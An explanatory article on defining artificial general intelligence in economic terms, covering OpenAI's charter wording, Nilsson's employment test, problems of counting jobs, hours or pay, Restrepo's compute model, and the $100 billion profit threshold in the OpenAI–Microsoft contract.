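# Defining AGI by profit, paid work and the output of a firm

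## Definitions of AGI by economic output, and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, but people who use the term disagree about what else it requires. Most definitions refer to mental ability. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the common version as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Other definitions are economic, and count a system as AGI based on the paid work it can do or the money it can make, regardless of how it thinks.

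Economic definitions set four kinds of threshold:

- A system does most paid work better than people do, which is roughly how the AI company OpenAI defined AGI in its charter of 2018.
- A system earns, or could earn, a stated sum of profit, such as the $100 billion or so in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.
- An AI builds and runs a profitable company; a test of this sort, with $1 million as the sum, comes from the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*.
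- AI matches a whole workforce, either that of one firm or that of a country.

METR also mentions 10% growth in world output. This figure measures the economy rather than any particular AI system, so it is closer to the idea of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

### Why define intelligence by work and money

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) hold that the variety of human intelligence makes a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI "practically impossible". They trace the history of measuring intelligence in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, sets a person's overall intellectual level, and a year later Binet and Simon devised a scale for French schoolchildren. Later psychologists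 found two problems with a single score: one person's skill can vary a good deal from field to field, and two people with the same overall level can have quite different strengths. Adams, Arel and colleagues still wanted a goal that a scattered research community could share, and they chose one about paid work.

Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, warns that the results can mislead when machines take tests made for people. Psychologists and educators developed those tests to tell one person from another, or to judge a human candidate's fitness. The tests leave out whatever their designers can take for granted in people, which a machine may lack.

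Single feats of intellect have not worked well as signs of general ability. Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to penetrate to the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would come very close to ultra-intelligence. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites both remarks and notes that machines overtook the best human players while AGI still seemed decades away. The essay also gives the example of a driverless car, which might have looked like proof of AGI in the 1960s, but which Google built partly by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand.

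In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen party and guesses whether it is a person or a machine. Suleyman argued in 2023 that AI had almost passed this test, and arguably already had, so the field needed a new one.

Work and profit have the advantage of already being measured for reasons unrelated to AI. Statistical agencies record jobs and wages, and auditors check profits. An employer who pays for work also has reason to check its quality. The results matter outside the laboratory because a machine that can do people's jobs affects wages and employment in a way that a high score on a puzzle does not. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a Substack essay, replaces the question of whether AI can think with whether it can "hold down a job".

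One defence goes further and treats AGI as only an economic idea. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in October 2025 that general intelligence resembles phlogiston, the substance that chemists once invoked to explain fire. In her view, the concept refers to nothing real, and researchers do better to study particular capabilities. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog post in reply, grants much of this and compares AGI with a word processor. Processing words takes many different capabilities, some of which typewriters already had and others of which still require paid writers. People still know what a word processor is, and it transformed secretarial work without covering all of it. AGI could be a similar bundle, covering enough intellectual tasks that employers stop hiring people for them. The comparison makes a fair case that the economic term can have a clear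 use without a theory of intelligence, but it leaves open how many tasks are enough.

### The 1997 definition and the employment test

Definitions of AGI by usefulness go back at least to *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud feared that factories able to copy themselves would produce weapons so fast that rival states would feel pressure to strike first. He thought advanced AI could create much the same danger even if the nanotechnology never worked. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

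Gubrud's argument depends mostly on the third part. He argues that people limit how fast a country can arm, because they get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and resist being herded into senseless wars. A machine that could replace them at any stage would remove that limit, however it worked inside. He therefore adds that such a system need not copy the brain, be "conscious", or have any competence beyond what its application requires. It only has to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

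This standard is demanding because "essentially any phase" covers much more than "most", so a system that could run the factory but not the mine would fall short. The definition sets no limit on cost, so a system would still qualify if it planned battles at a hundred times a general's salary. The first part of the definition fits awkwardly with the rest because, read literally, it excludes a machine that did all the work but was simpler than a brain.

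Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader in AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson would measure progress toward passing by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage.

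Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) described to students as a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His sample of 22 includes paralegal, proofreader and computer programmer, but it also counts physical work, such as roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. METR's working definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. A system with no body that did every desk job at an expert level would meet METR's definition but be unable to do about half the jobs in Nilsson's sample.

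He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult because nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of them. No one person does them all, however, and MIRI concedes that the test is a bit "unfair" for this reason. It answers that many unusually skilled people could qualify for nearly any job on the list if they had a lifetime to train for each. A machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could do that training much faster. The answer is reasonable, but it changes the test, because the machine now gets credit for being able to learn any job.

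The fraction also needs a rule for counting jobs, which the passage does not supply. If every job title counts once, geographer counts as much as retail salesperson, although far more people work in retail sales. Weighting the titles by number of workers or by wages would give the same machines a different score. Someone must also judge whether a machine does a job "acceptably". MIRI proposes a canonical list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. This would make the test repeatable, but it would also bring back Davis's worry, because examiners designed those exams for people.

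In the abstract of his article, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson writes that real human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. The article does not claim the converse, that a high score on the employment test proves general intelligence. Fifteen hundred separate machines, each built for one job, could pass the test without any of them having general ability. Nilsson knew of this approach and advised against it. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs.

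Adams and colleagues illustrate the difference with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming, which they liken to brain surgery on a worker at every change of task. They adopted Nilsson's goal for their roadmap, but their milestones follow a child's mental development from birth to adulthood rather than the share of jobs done.

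### Revenue, run rate, net income and consumer surplus

Some thresholds are sums of money, and what a firm "made" can loosely refer to several figures. If a firm sells $10 billion of services in a year, its revenue is $10 billion. Suppose it spends $7 billion on operations, such as staff, computers and electricity, and another $1 billion on interest and tax. The remaining $2 billion is its net income, which is what most people mean by profit.

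Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Suppose the firm is growing and takes in $1.2 billion in December. Its run rate is twelve times that, or $14.4 billion, even though it sold only $10 billion in the year. The figure is useful for a company whose sales change quickly, but it is based on the assumption that sales will stay at the latest month's level, and it excludes costs. If operations had cost $12 billion that year, the firm would have made a loss, but its run rate would still be $14.4 billion.

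Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. If this firm's customers would have paid $30 billion for the services they bought for $10 billion, they are $20 billion better off. The firm's accounts don't record that gain, so economists have to estimate it, for instance by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service, or by watching how much they buy at different prices.

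Whether a system has reached a threshold can depend on which figure is used. If the threshold is $10 billion, this firm's revenue meets it, the consumer surplus it creates is double that amount, and its net income falls $8 billion short.

### Capability conditions and outcome conditions

A capability condition is a threshold that a system meets when it could do something, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An outcome condition requires the result to have occurred, such as profit booked or jobs replaced. A machine that could do all the work of a paralegal, as well as a good paralegal and for less money, would meet a capability condition but fail an outcome condition if no law firm ever used it. Regulators might forbid it, clients might insist on a person, or the laboratory that built it might keep it to itself.

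Nilsson began his article by requiring programs to perform human jobs. Later, as MIRI points out, he set aside whether anyone had actually automated the jobs and proposed to test "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Whip makers lost their trade because people stopped driving buggies, so counting their jobs as automated would have credited machines with a skill they never showed.

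The opposite error is also possible, because people may keep jobs that machines could do better. Foresight Institute cites the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that a party that is better at everything still gains by trading with a weaker one, as long as their relative strengths differ. Suppose a machine can draft ten contracts or clean ten rooms in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or clean five rooms. Moving one hour of machine time from cleaning to drafting adds ten contracts but leaves ten rooms uncleaned. A person can clean those rooms in two hours, which they would otherwise have spent drafting two contracts. The same number of rooms get cleaned and the total rises by eight contracts, so while machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave some cleaning to people.

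An outcome condition that requires machines to replace people in jobs might then go unmet long after machines had outperformed people at every job on the list. Ricardo's law does not imply that anyone will earn a living wage, though. *Robo Habilis* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who describes a future in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to subsist.

Small changes of wording can turn a capability condition into an outcome condition, as when "able to earn" a sum becomes "has earned" it. Gubrud's "usable" describes a capability. The word-processor comparison describes an outcome, because people use the machine instead of hiring. METR's working definition, AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", can be read either way, because "automates" could mean that the system is able to do the work or that it is already doing it.

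The two conditions also require different evidence. Accounts and employment records can show that an outcome has occurred, but they may do so years after the machine was able to do the work, because AGI's effect on jobs will depend partly on adoption rates and regulatory barriers, according to METR. A capability could be shown sooner, but somebody would first have to design a trial of the machine at the work, choose the judges, and persuade other people that the trial resembles the job.

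## Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In it, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft later used the same definition. Both the promise and the contract can therefore depend on this phrase, but the charter doesn't define any of the words in it.

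OpenAI has not kept to one wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on the company's website, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the economic test. *Our principles*, by chief executive Sam Altman (2026), repeats the mission without defining AGI. Andrej Karpathy, who was at OpenAI when it started, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI originally meant a system that could do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". A machine that beat people at 60% of jobs but was useless at the rest would meet the charter's definition but not Karpathy's. One that only matched people at every job would meet Karpathy's but not the charter's, which requires AGI to outperform humans.

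### Autonomy, performance and the human comparison

"Highly autonomous" distinguishes a machine that does the work from a tool that helps a person do it. A spreadsheet makes an accountant more productive, but the accountant still has to run it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, takes the charter's wording as support for the view that AGI is AI that replaces workers one for one.

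Karpathy expects partial automation for a while. He suggests that AI in a call centre might handle 80% of the volume and pass the other 20% to people, who would also supervise teams of five AIs. AI would then do most of the work as measured by calls, but whether it did so autonomously would depend on how much of its output the supervisors had to review.

Checking an AI system's work can take up most of the time it saves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a gap between what AI agents can carry out on their own and what people can afford to verify. Suppose a system drafts a legal brief in a minute, a lawyer needs six hours to check it, and she could have written it herself in eight. The system drafted the brief alone but saved her only two hours. The charter has no rule for such a case. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) graded several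 definitions of AGI on how suitable they were for settling public disputes. He gave the charter only a "partial" mark on autonomy because it mentions autonomy without giving a condition that anyone could verify. He graded the definitions alone, so the marks are one reader's judgment, but this one is hard to dispute.

A definition of AGI can drop the requirement that a system be highly autonomous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can perform most economically valuable work "at or above human level" across a wide range of domains. It emphasises measurable performance rather than a system's pursuit of its own goals. A system that needed a person to set it every task could meet this definition, though few people would call it highly autonomous.

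"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Suppose a translation system makes twice as many errors as a professional, but finishes in a second and costs a hundredth as much. A poetry publisher would still hire the professional, while a shop with a million product listings would use the system. Surveys of AI researchers address this ambiguity by asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The translation system would not meet that standard because it makes more errors than the professional.

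*Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts the charter with Google's wording, under which AI only has to be "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The difference between matching and beating people matters most in jobs where good workers already make almost no mistakes. A machine can match a careful bookkeeper's accuracy but can barely exceed it, so in such jobs "outperform" has to mean working faster or at lower cost.

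The charter also doesn't specify which humans the AI must outperform. The average member of the public would be a poor choice, because the average person can't perform surgery and even a dangerously bad robot surgeon might do better. Aguilera Briones more sensibly takes the comparison to be with workers in each occupation, but he points out that the charter doesn't set a percentile. An AI that does better work than 60 of every 100 accountants outperforms the typical accountant but not the best. The standard also depends on the accountants' tools, and if they may use AI, it rises with each new release.

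*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a framework by Google DeepMind researchers that compares a system's performance with human levels and grades its generality separately. The performance levels, from lowest to highest, are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". An economic definition could borrow this method and require, for instance, expert performance in most occupations. The definition would then be clearer, but it would have several thresholds where the charter has one.

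The charter, like Nilsson's employment test, requires more breadth than any one person has, however strict the comparison within each job. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases its standard on the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and calls the result "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The charter's threshold is economy-level. The plural "systems" softens the breadth requirement a little, since it seems to allow several machines to share the work.

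### Paid work and physical work

The simplest reading of "economically valuable work" is work that somebody pays for. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that a definition based on such work assumes other kinds are less valuable, which is a moral judgment. Even within paid work, pay is an imperfect measure of value. A city might spend $2 million a year on its water engineers and lose far more in one week without them. Their wages depend on both the importance of the job and how many other people could do it.

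The charter does not exclude paid physical work, such as roofing and nursing. People now commonly count only digital knowledge work, which Karpathy calls "a major concession". He guesses that work someone could do from home makes up 10% to 20% of the economy. If he is right, a system that did every remote job perfectly would still be far short of "most". He also says that he doesn't know the numbers, so his guess is useful only for illustrating how much difference it makes to exclude physical work.

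*A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors and moving parts. That is a good reason when defining mental ability, but not when defining paid work. A householder with a leaking roof pays to have it repaired, and a system that can only explain the repair has not done the job. *Unsocial Intelligence* adds that physical tasks seem no harder to specify than mental ones, and treats leaving them out as another value judgment. The charter's plain wording therefore includes physical work, and excluding it creates a different definition that is much easier to meet.

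### How the unit decides what counts as "most"

Suppose an economy has only two jobs. Job A takes 50 hours a week at $20 an hour, and job B takes 30 hours at $60. AI can do job A but not job B.

| Unit | Job A | Job B | Share that AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Hours | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,800 | about 36% |

If "most" means more than half, the AI passes when work is measured by hours, fails when it is measured by pay, and reaches exactly half when it is measured by job titles. If the AI could do job B instead, it would fail by hours and pass by pay. Measuring by hours therefore favours machines that can do many hours of low-paid work, while measuring by pay favours machines that can do the work of highly paid professionals.

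Counting tasks gives yet another result. If every job consists of ten equal tasks and AI can do seven of them in each, it can do 70% of all tasks but no whole job. Karpathy prefers to count tasks, but warns that society will regroup them into different jobs according to what machines can do. An employer might give one person the three remaining tasks from several old jobs, creating a new job made up entirely of work that AI cannot do.

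People also disagree about how much is "most". In ordinary English, 51% is enough. Aguilera Briones describes a threshold common in forecasting and risk work that requires AI to be able to automate more than 90% of economic roles. A machine could meet the lower threshold and still be some way from replacing the great majority of workers. "Economically valuable" suggests measuring work by pay, since hours and job titles do not reflect value, but the charter does not specify this. A company that wanted to announce AGI, or avoid announcing it, could therefore choose the unit after seeing the results.

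### The case for the charter definition

The main advantage of the charter's definition, as of any definition based on work, is that jobs matter to people outside the laboratory. Aguilera Briones considers this the strongest defence of economic definitions because it connects an abstract debate to a social consequence that people can measure.

The definition also takes its list of tasks from outside the AI industry. Someone who claims general ability based on test scores can choose tests that suit the machine. Employers and customers create jobs for their own reasons, and those jobs include a lot of awkward, poorly documented work that no researcher would think to turn into a test. An evaluator still has to decide where one occupation ends and another begins, but has less freedom to leave out the difficult parts.

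The phrase's vagueness matters little in clear cases. A system that did nearly every job, at a desk or on a building site, better, faster and more cheaply than the best workers would satisfy every reading above, while a chess program would satisfy none. OpenAI wrote the phrase to state a purpose when it considered the timeline uncertain, and a precise threshold chosen in 2018 might well have become outdated. Karpathy says he was happy with the definition he remembers and has stuck to it while other people have made up new ones.

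This defence is much weaker when someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived on a particular date. The dispute is then over the middle cases, and the charter gives nobody the job of settling them. Aguilera Briones adds that OpenAI has financial interests on both sides. Announcing AGI could help it raise money, while delaying the announcement could help it avoid regulatory and contractual consequences. He does not conclude that the company has acted on either interest, only that the definition leaves the decision to a party with something to gain.

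### Work that changes once machines do it

Even complete rules for counting would leave a problem, because the work itself changes. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) argues that if a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work, that work will become less valuable, and people will mostly stop doing it and find other things to do. Someone a thousand years ago would not have believed that very few people would work in agriculture, or that many would be management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers. Togelius thinks it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever work they come up with in response to that technology.

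He also applies the argument to the past. A language model sent to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery, would have little economic use because it could not sow fields, milk cows or build a boat. It could give advice, but a poor farming economy can support only a few advisers. The share of valuable work a machine could do would therefore vary from century to century, even if its abilities stayed the same.

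Suppose 60 of 100 equally paid workers farm and the other 40 do everything else. Machines then take over all the farming. They now do 60% of the work that existed before they came, which is "most" by hours, pay and number of workers.

The 60 former farmers find new jobs. Food becomes cheap, and because people can eat only so much, they spend the money they save on other things, until farming makes up 5% of all spending. The machines still do all the farming, but that is now only 5% of the economy's valuable work. They therefore no longer outperform humans at most economically valuable work, although they are just as capable as before.

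The two results come from two baskets of work. A fixed basket contains the jobs of a stated past year, and a current basket contains the jobs that exist at the time of the test. The current basket gives an even lower figure if it includes only jobs that people still hold. No person farms any longer, so farming drops out and the machines score zero. A machine then gets no credit for work it has completely taken over, and can pass only by being better than people at jobs they have kept anyway.

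Togelius's history is sound, but his conclusion needs a further assumption. Tractors could not do other jobs, such as rheumatology, so farm workers had other work to move into. A machine that could learn new jobs as quickly as people do could take up that work too, and Nilsson wanted this sort of "educable" system. The disagreement is over whether people would keep inventing valuable work that such a machine could not learn, and the history of narrower machines cannot settle it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that a key role for people in the long term will be "deciding what is worth doing". If people remain better at that and others will pay them for it, Togelius could still be right.

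### Dating the basket

The simplest way to repair the definition is to count only the jobs that existed in a given year. The 90% threshold that Aguilera Briones describes refers to the economic roles of 2025 and concerns what machines can do. Under such a rule, machines that have passed cannot later fail because new jobs appear. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls the charter definition "not assessable" because evaluators would have to test machines against an ever-growing set of tasks. Fixing the year also answers this objection, since the number of 2025 jobs is large but no longer grows.

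With a dated basket, however, AI can get credit for ordinary mechanisation. If the basket dates from before the farm machinery in the example was introduced, that machinery would count as outperforming humans at most work, though nobody would call it AGI. Raising the threshold from half to 90% excludes this case, since 60% is no longer enough, but a long series of narrow machines could still reach 90% together.

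ParrotRobot (2025), in the LessWrong forum thread *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, worries about measuring AGI against a fixed basket of today's tasks. If people gradually wrote more software over 50 years until it could do half of those tasks, it would count as AGI by this measure, though the change would have felt like normal economic growth to those who lived through it.

The basket of jobs also goes out of date. By 2050, some jobs from 2025 may have no human workers left to compare a machine with, and people may no longer care how well a machine does them. An evaluator could move the basket's date forward every ten years, but each move would change the standard and bring back part of the problem that fixing the date was meant to solve.

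### Counting after the economy adjusts

ParrotRobot prefers to ask whether AI can still perform more than half of economically valuable work after the economy has adjusted. If it can, income from AI would make up more than half of national output, and income from human labour much less than half. In a simple economic model with a continuous range of tasks, this corresponds to AI doing more than half of them. The test rightly excludes farm machinery, which doesn't produce half of today's output even though more than half of England's people once worked in agriculture.

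In reply, another user, robo, imagines someone in 1800 who telephones the year 2025 to find out how important mechanised farming will be. The caller asks what share of the economy it makes up, then asks the same about top hats, and hears a tiny number each time. He concludes that neither will matter much to humanity. He is wrong because he measures importance at 2025 prices, when mechanised farming is cheap because it has been so successful.

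The same thing could happen with AI. Robo worries about a world where AI can do any remote job for almost nothing but human manual work is still valuable. Suppose 70 of 100 equally paid workers do desk work, and AI takes over all of it at a price close to zero. People spend what they save on building, nursing and repairs, and desk work falls to 10% of spending. AI then scores 10% on ParrotRobot's test, and every further cut in its price would lower the score.

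ParrotRobot accepts the result. People in that world would not say they had AGI, since they could see that machines couldn't do most of what humans did. Both users have a point, because they want the definition for different purposes. A fixed basket shows how much of a familiar economy machines could take over, which helps someone prepare for the change. ParrotRobot's test shows how much valuable work remains for people afterwards.

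Waiting for an adjustment could take decades, so a government that wanted to act when AGI arrived would learn of it long afterward. The income test also depends on competition. AI's share of income would be high if one company owned the only capable AI and charged almost as much as the workers it replaced, but the share could collapse if ten companies sold equally good systems at cost, even though the machines would be doing the same work.

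### Requiring all work instead of most

Some economists avoid the choice of basket by replacing "most" with "all". Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, or compute. His starting equation for any one kind of work, which he labels ω, is:

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

X is the total amount of that work done, L is the amount people do, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If a unit of bookkeeping takes 10 units of compute, then 1,000 units of compute add 100 units of bookkeeping to whatever people produce. If α is infinite, no amount of compute can do the work. In Restrepo's model, the economy has AGI when α is finite for every kind of work.

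This definition includes physical work, because Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires. It also includes work that depends on human contact, such as therapy. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a "human touch", for instance through a system that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. This is an assumption of the model, and it is less convincing where customers are paying for a person to do the work. For example, people who go to a recital to see a particular pianist may not accept a machine instead, even if it plays every note flawlessly.

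Replacing "most" with "all" removes the problem of units. If machines can do every job, they can do 100% of the work whether it is measured in jobs, hours or pay. Changes in spending can't alter that result, and neither can new jobs, provided that the list covers work nobody has invented yet. Restrepo's formal premise covers "all valuable work", but he also describes AGI as able to do all the work that humans *currently* do. Togelius's objection still applies to this narrower description.

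A single exception can defeat this standard. A system that did everything except repair antique clocks would not qualify, and no test could show that a system would be able to do every future job. Restrepo's version is also lenient in one respect, because it requires only that the compute be finite. A machine that used a power station's entire output to replace one barber would count. Another definition among economists requires machines to perform all economically useful tasks *more productively* than people. This restores the charter's requirement that machines outperform humans, but it is even harder to meet because they must do so in every trade.

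### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo's model also shows why the share of jobs that machines have taken could be a poor guide to whether AGI exists. He divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow without limit while both stay bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

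Restrepo shows that if compute grows without limit, machines will eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose only people maintained the power grid while machines expanded the rest of the economy. The number of people would limit maintenance, and each extra hour of it would become more valuable as the economy grew. Eventually an hour would be worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and machines would start doing maintenance too. An hour of supplementary work need never become worth that much. He raises the possibility that much of today's work is supplementary and will never be automated.

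Suppose 70 of 100 workers do supplementary work and keep their jobs, while machines take over the other 30. AGI exists on Restrepo's definition, since machines could do all 100 jobs. Measured by jobs taken, machines do only 30% of the work. Measured by income, they do nearly all of it in the long run, because compute keeps growing and human labour does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's total compute might one day reach 10^54. Ten billion brains would add only 10^28. These results show that three ways of measuring "most" can give different answers in one economy, but they follow from his premises and are not evidence that AGI will arrive or that compute will grow that far.

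The model is also a problem for definitions that require machines to be cheaper than people. In the model's long run, people who work alongside machines earn what the replacement compute would cost. People whose supplementary work remains entirely human earn less than that, so nobody automates their jobs. Machines are therefore never cheaper than the people still working, even though they can do everything those people do. A fair cost comparison must use wages from before the machines arrived, so a dated basket must include wages as well as jobs.

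## The $100 billion profit condition in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI under a contract that would end some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI built AGI. The contract adopted the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so that definition now determined who could use the technology and for how long. In 2023 the companies added a second condition, "sufficient AGI", which a system would meet if it could generate the profits that OpenAI owed its early investors, about $100 billion in total. Some press reports then wrongly described that sum as the companies' definition of AGI.

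### The 2019 contract

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2017 its founders worried that building AGI would take more money than donors would give, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which capped its investors' profits.

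In a term sheet of August 2018, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI advised these investors to view a stake "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI also warned that it might never make a profit and was free to put all its cash flow back into research.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment entitled it to up to $20 billion of OpenAI's profits. Microsoft also agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and became OpenAI's only cloud computing supplier. In return, it received an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 widened its rights to OpenAI's technology.

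OpenAI excluded AGI from its deal with Microsoft. In 2019 it said publicly that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Such a licence needs a rule for deciding when AGI has been reached, and the contract took that rule from OpenAI's charter.

The public could not read the contract until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk's case. A news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), quotes the 36-page document's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The contract uses "system" where the charter uses "systems". Microsoft's lawyers could therefore have argued that separate systems for software, accounting and running warehouses did not count as AGI, even if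 together they outperformed people at most work.

When OpenAI announced the investment in 2019, it described AGI differently, as a system able to master a field "to the world-expert level" and to master more fields than any one human. An AI that knew more medicine, law and physics than specialists, but needed a person to direct every step, could fit that description. It would not meet the contract's definition, which requires a high degree of autonomy.

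OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether the company had reached AGI. Under the 2018 term sheet, the directors of the nonprofit owed their legal duties "exclusively to the Nonprofit". Microsoft had therefore accepted that people who owed it no such duty could end part of its licence. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft had access to the technology through 2030, and they call a decision by the board the only risk to that access.

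Microsoft may have accepted this risk because AGI seemed remote. GeekWire describes an early debate among its executives about supporting OpenAI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, said he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in ...". An executive who thought that way would have expected to lose little by giving up rights to AGI, although the remark is only indirect evidence of why Microsoft signed.

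### Where the $100 billion came from

Each time Microsoft invested, the companies agreed on the most it could ever receive in return. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* gives the amounts:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
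| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

The total matches the $92 billion return that Microsoft set as its goal in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

The news outlet The Information reported the link between these limits and AGI in December 2024. According to the passage that Willison quotes, the 2023 agreement treats AGI as achieved only when OpenAI has systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors are entitled. OpenAI put those profits at about $100 billion in documents it gave to investors. If Microsoft's share was $92 billion, the other early investors' share would have been roughly $8 billion, but this estimate is imprecise because the $100 billion total is approximate.

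The $100 billion threshold therefore came from the amount Microsoft had invested and the multiples it had negotiated, not from an estimate of how much an AGI should earn. If Microsoft had invested half as much at each date on the same terms, its limits would have added up to $46 billion, and the threshold would have been a little over half as high, even with the same AI systems.

The $60 billion limit was also due to increase by 20% a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded and the first one applied that month, the limit became $72 billion in 2025 and $86.4 billion in 2026. Adding the two older limits gives totals of $104 billion and $118.4 billion for those years, and the total would have passed $210 billion by January 2030. The Information's report, as Willison quotes it, gives a single sum and does not make clear whether the AGI threshold would have risen too. If it did, AGI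 would have become harder to reach under the contract each year, even with no change in the technology.

Meeting the $100 billion threshold would not necessarily have brought the nonprofit its share of the profits. According to the court's order, the profit cap for OpenAI LP as a whole was "north of $250 billion", and the partnership had to reach that cap before sharing the remaining profits with the nonprofit. On those figures, OpenAI could have reached sufficient AGI with more than half of the capped profits still to earn.

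### How OpenAI could have claimed sufficient AGI

According to Wired, OpenAI could claim to have reached sufficient AGI before earning the profit. It had to show evidence that its system could generate the money, and Microsoft could not unreasonably dispute that evidence. Sufficient AGI was therefore a condition on the system's capability, stated as a sum of money.

An outcome condition, based on booked profit, would have suited this contract badly because it would have depended on how much OpenAI chose to spend. The company had reserved the right to reinvest all its cash flow, so it could have owned an extremely lucrative system and still reported no profit for years. A system that earned $20 billion a year would also have taken five years to reach $100 billion, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to AGI throughout.

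Relying on a system's ability to earn the profit created a different problem, because OpenAI would have had to prove its case with forecasts. For example, OpenAI might forecast that a new system would earn a profit of $20 billion a year and reach $100 billion in five years. Microsoft's economists might reply that rivals would release equally good systems after two years and force prices down, leaving OpenAI with $2 billion a year. The system would then earn $40 billion in the first two years and take another 30 years to earn the remaining $60 billion.

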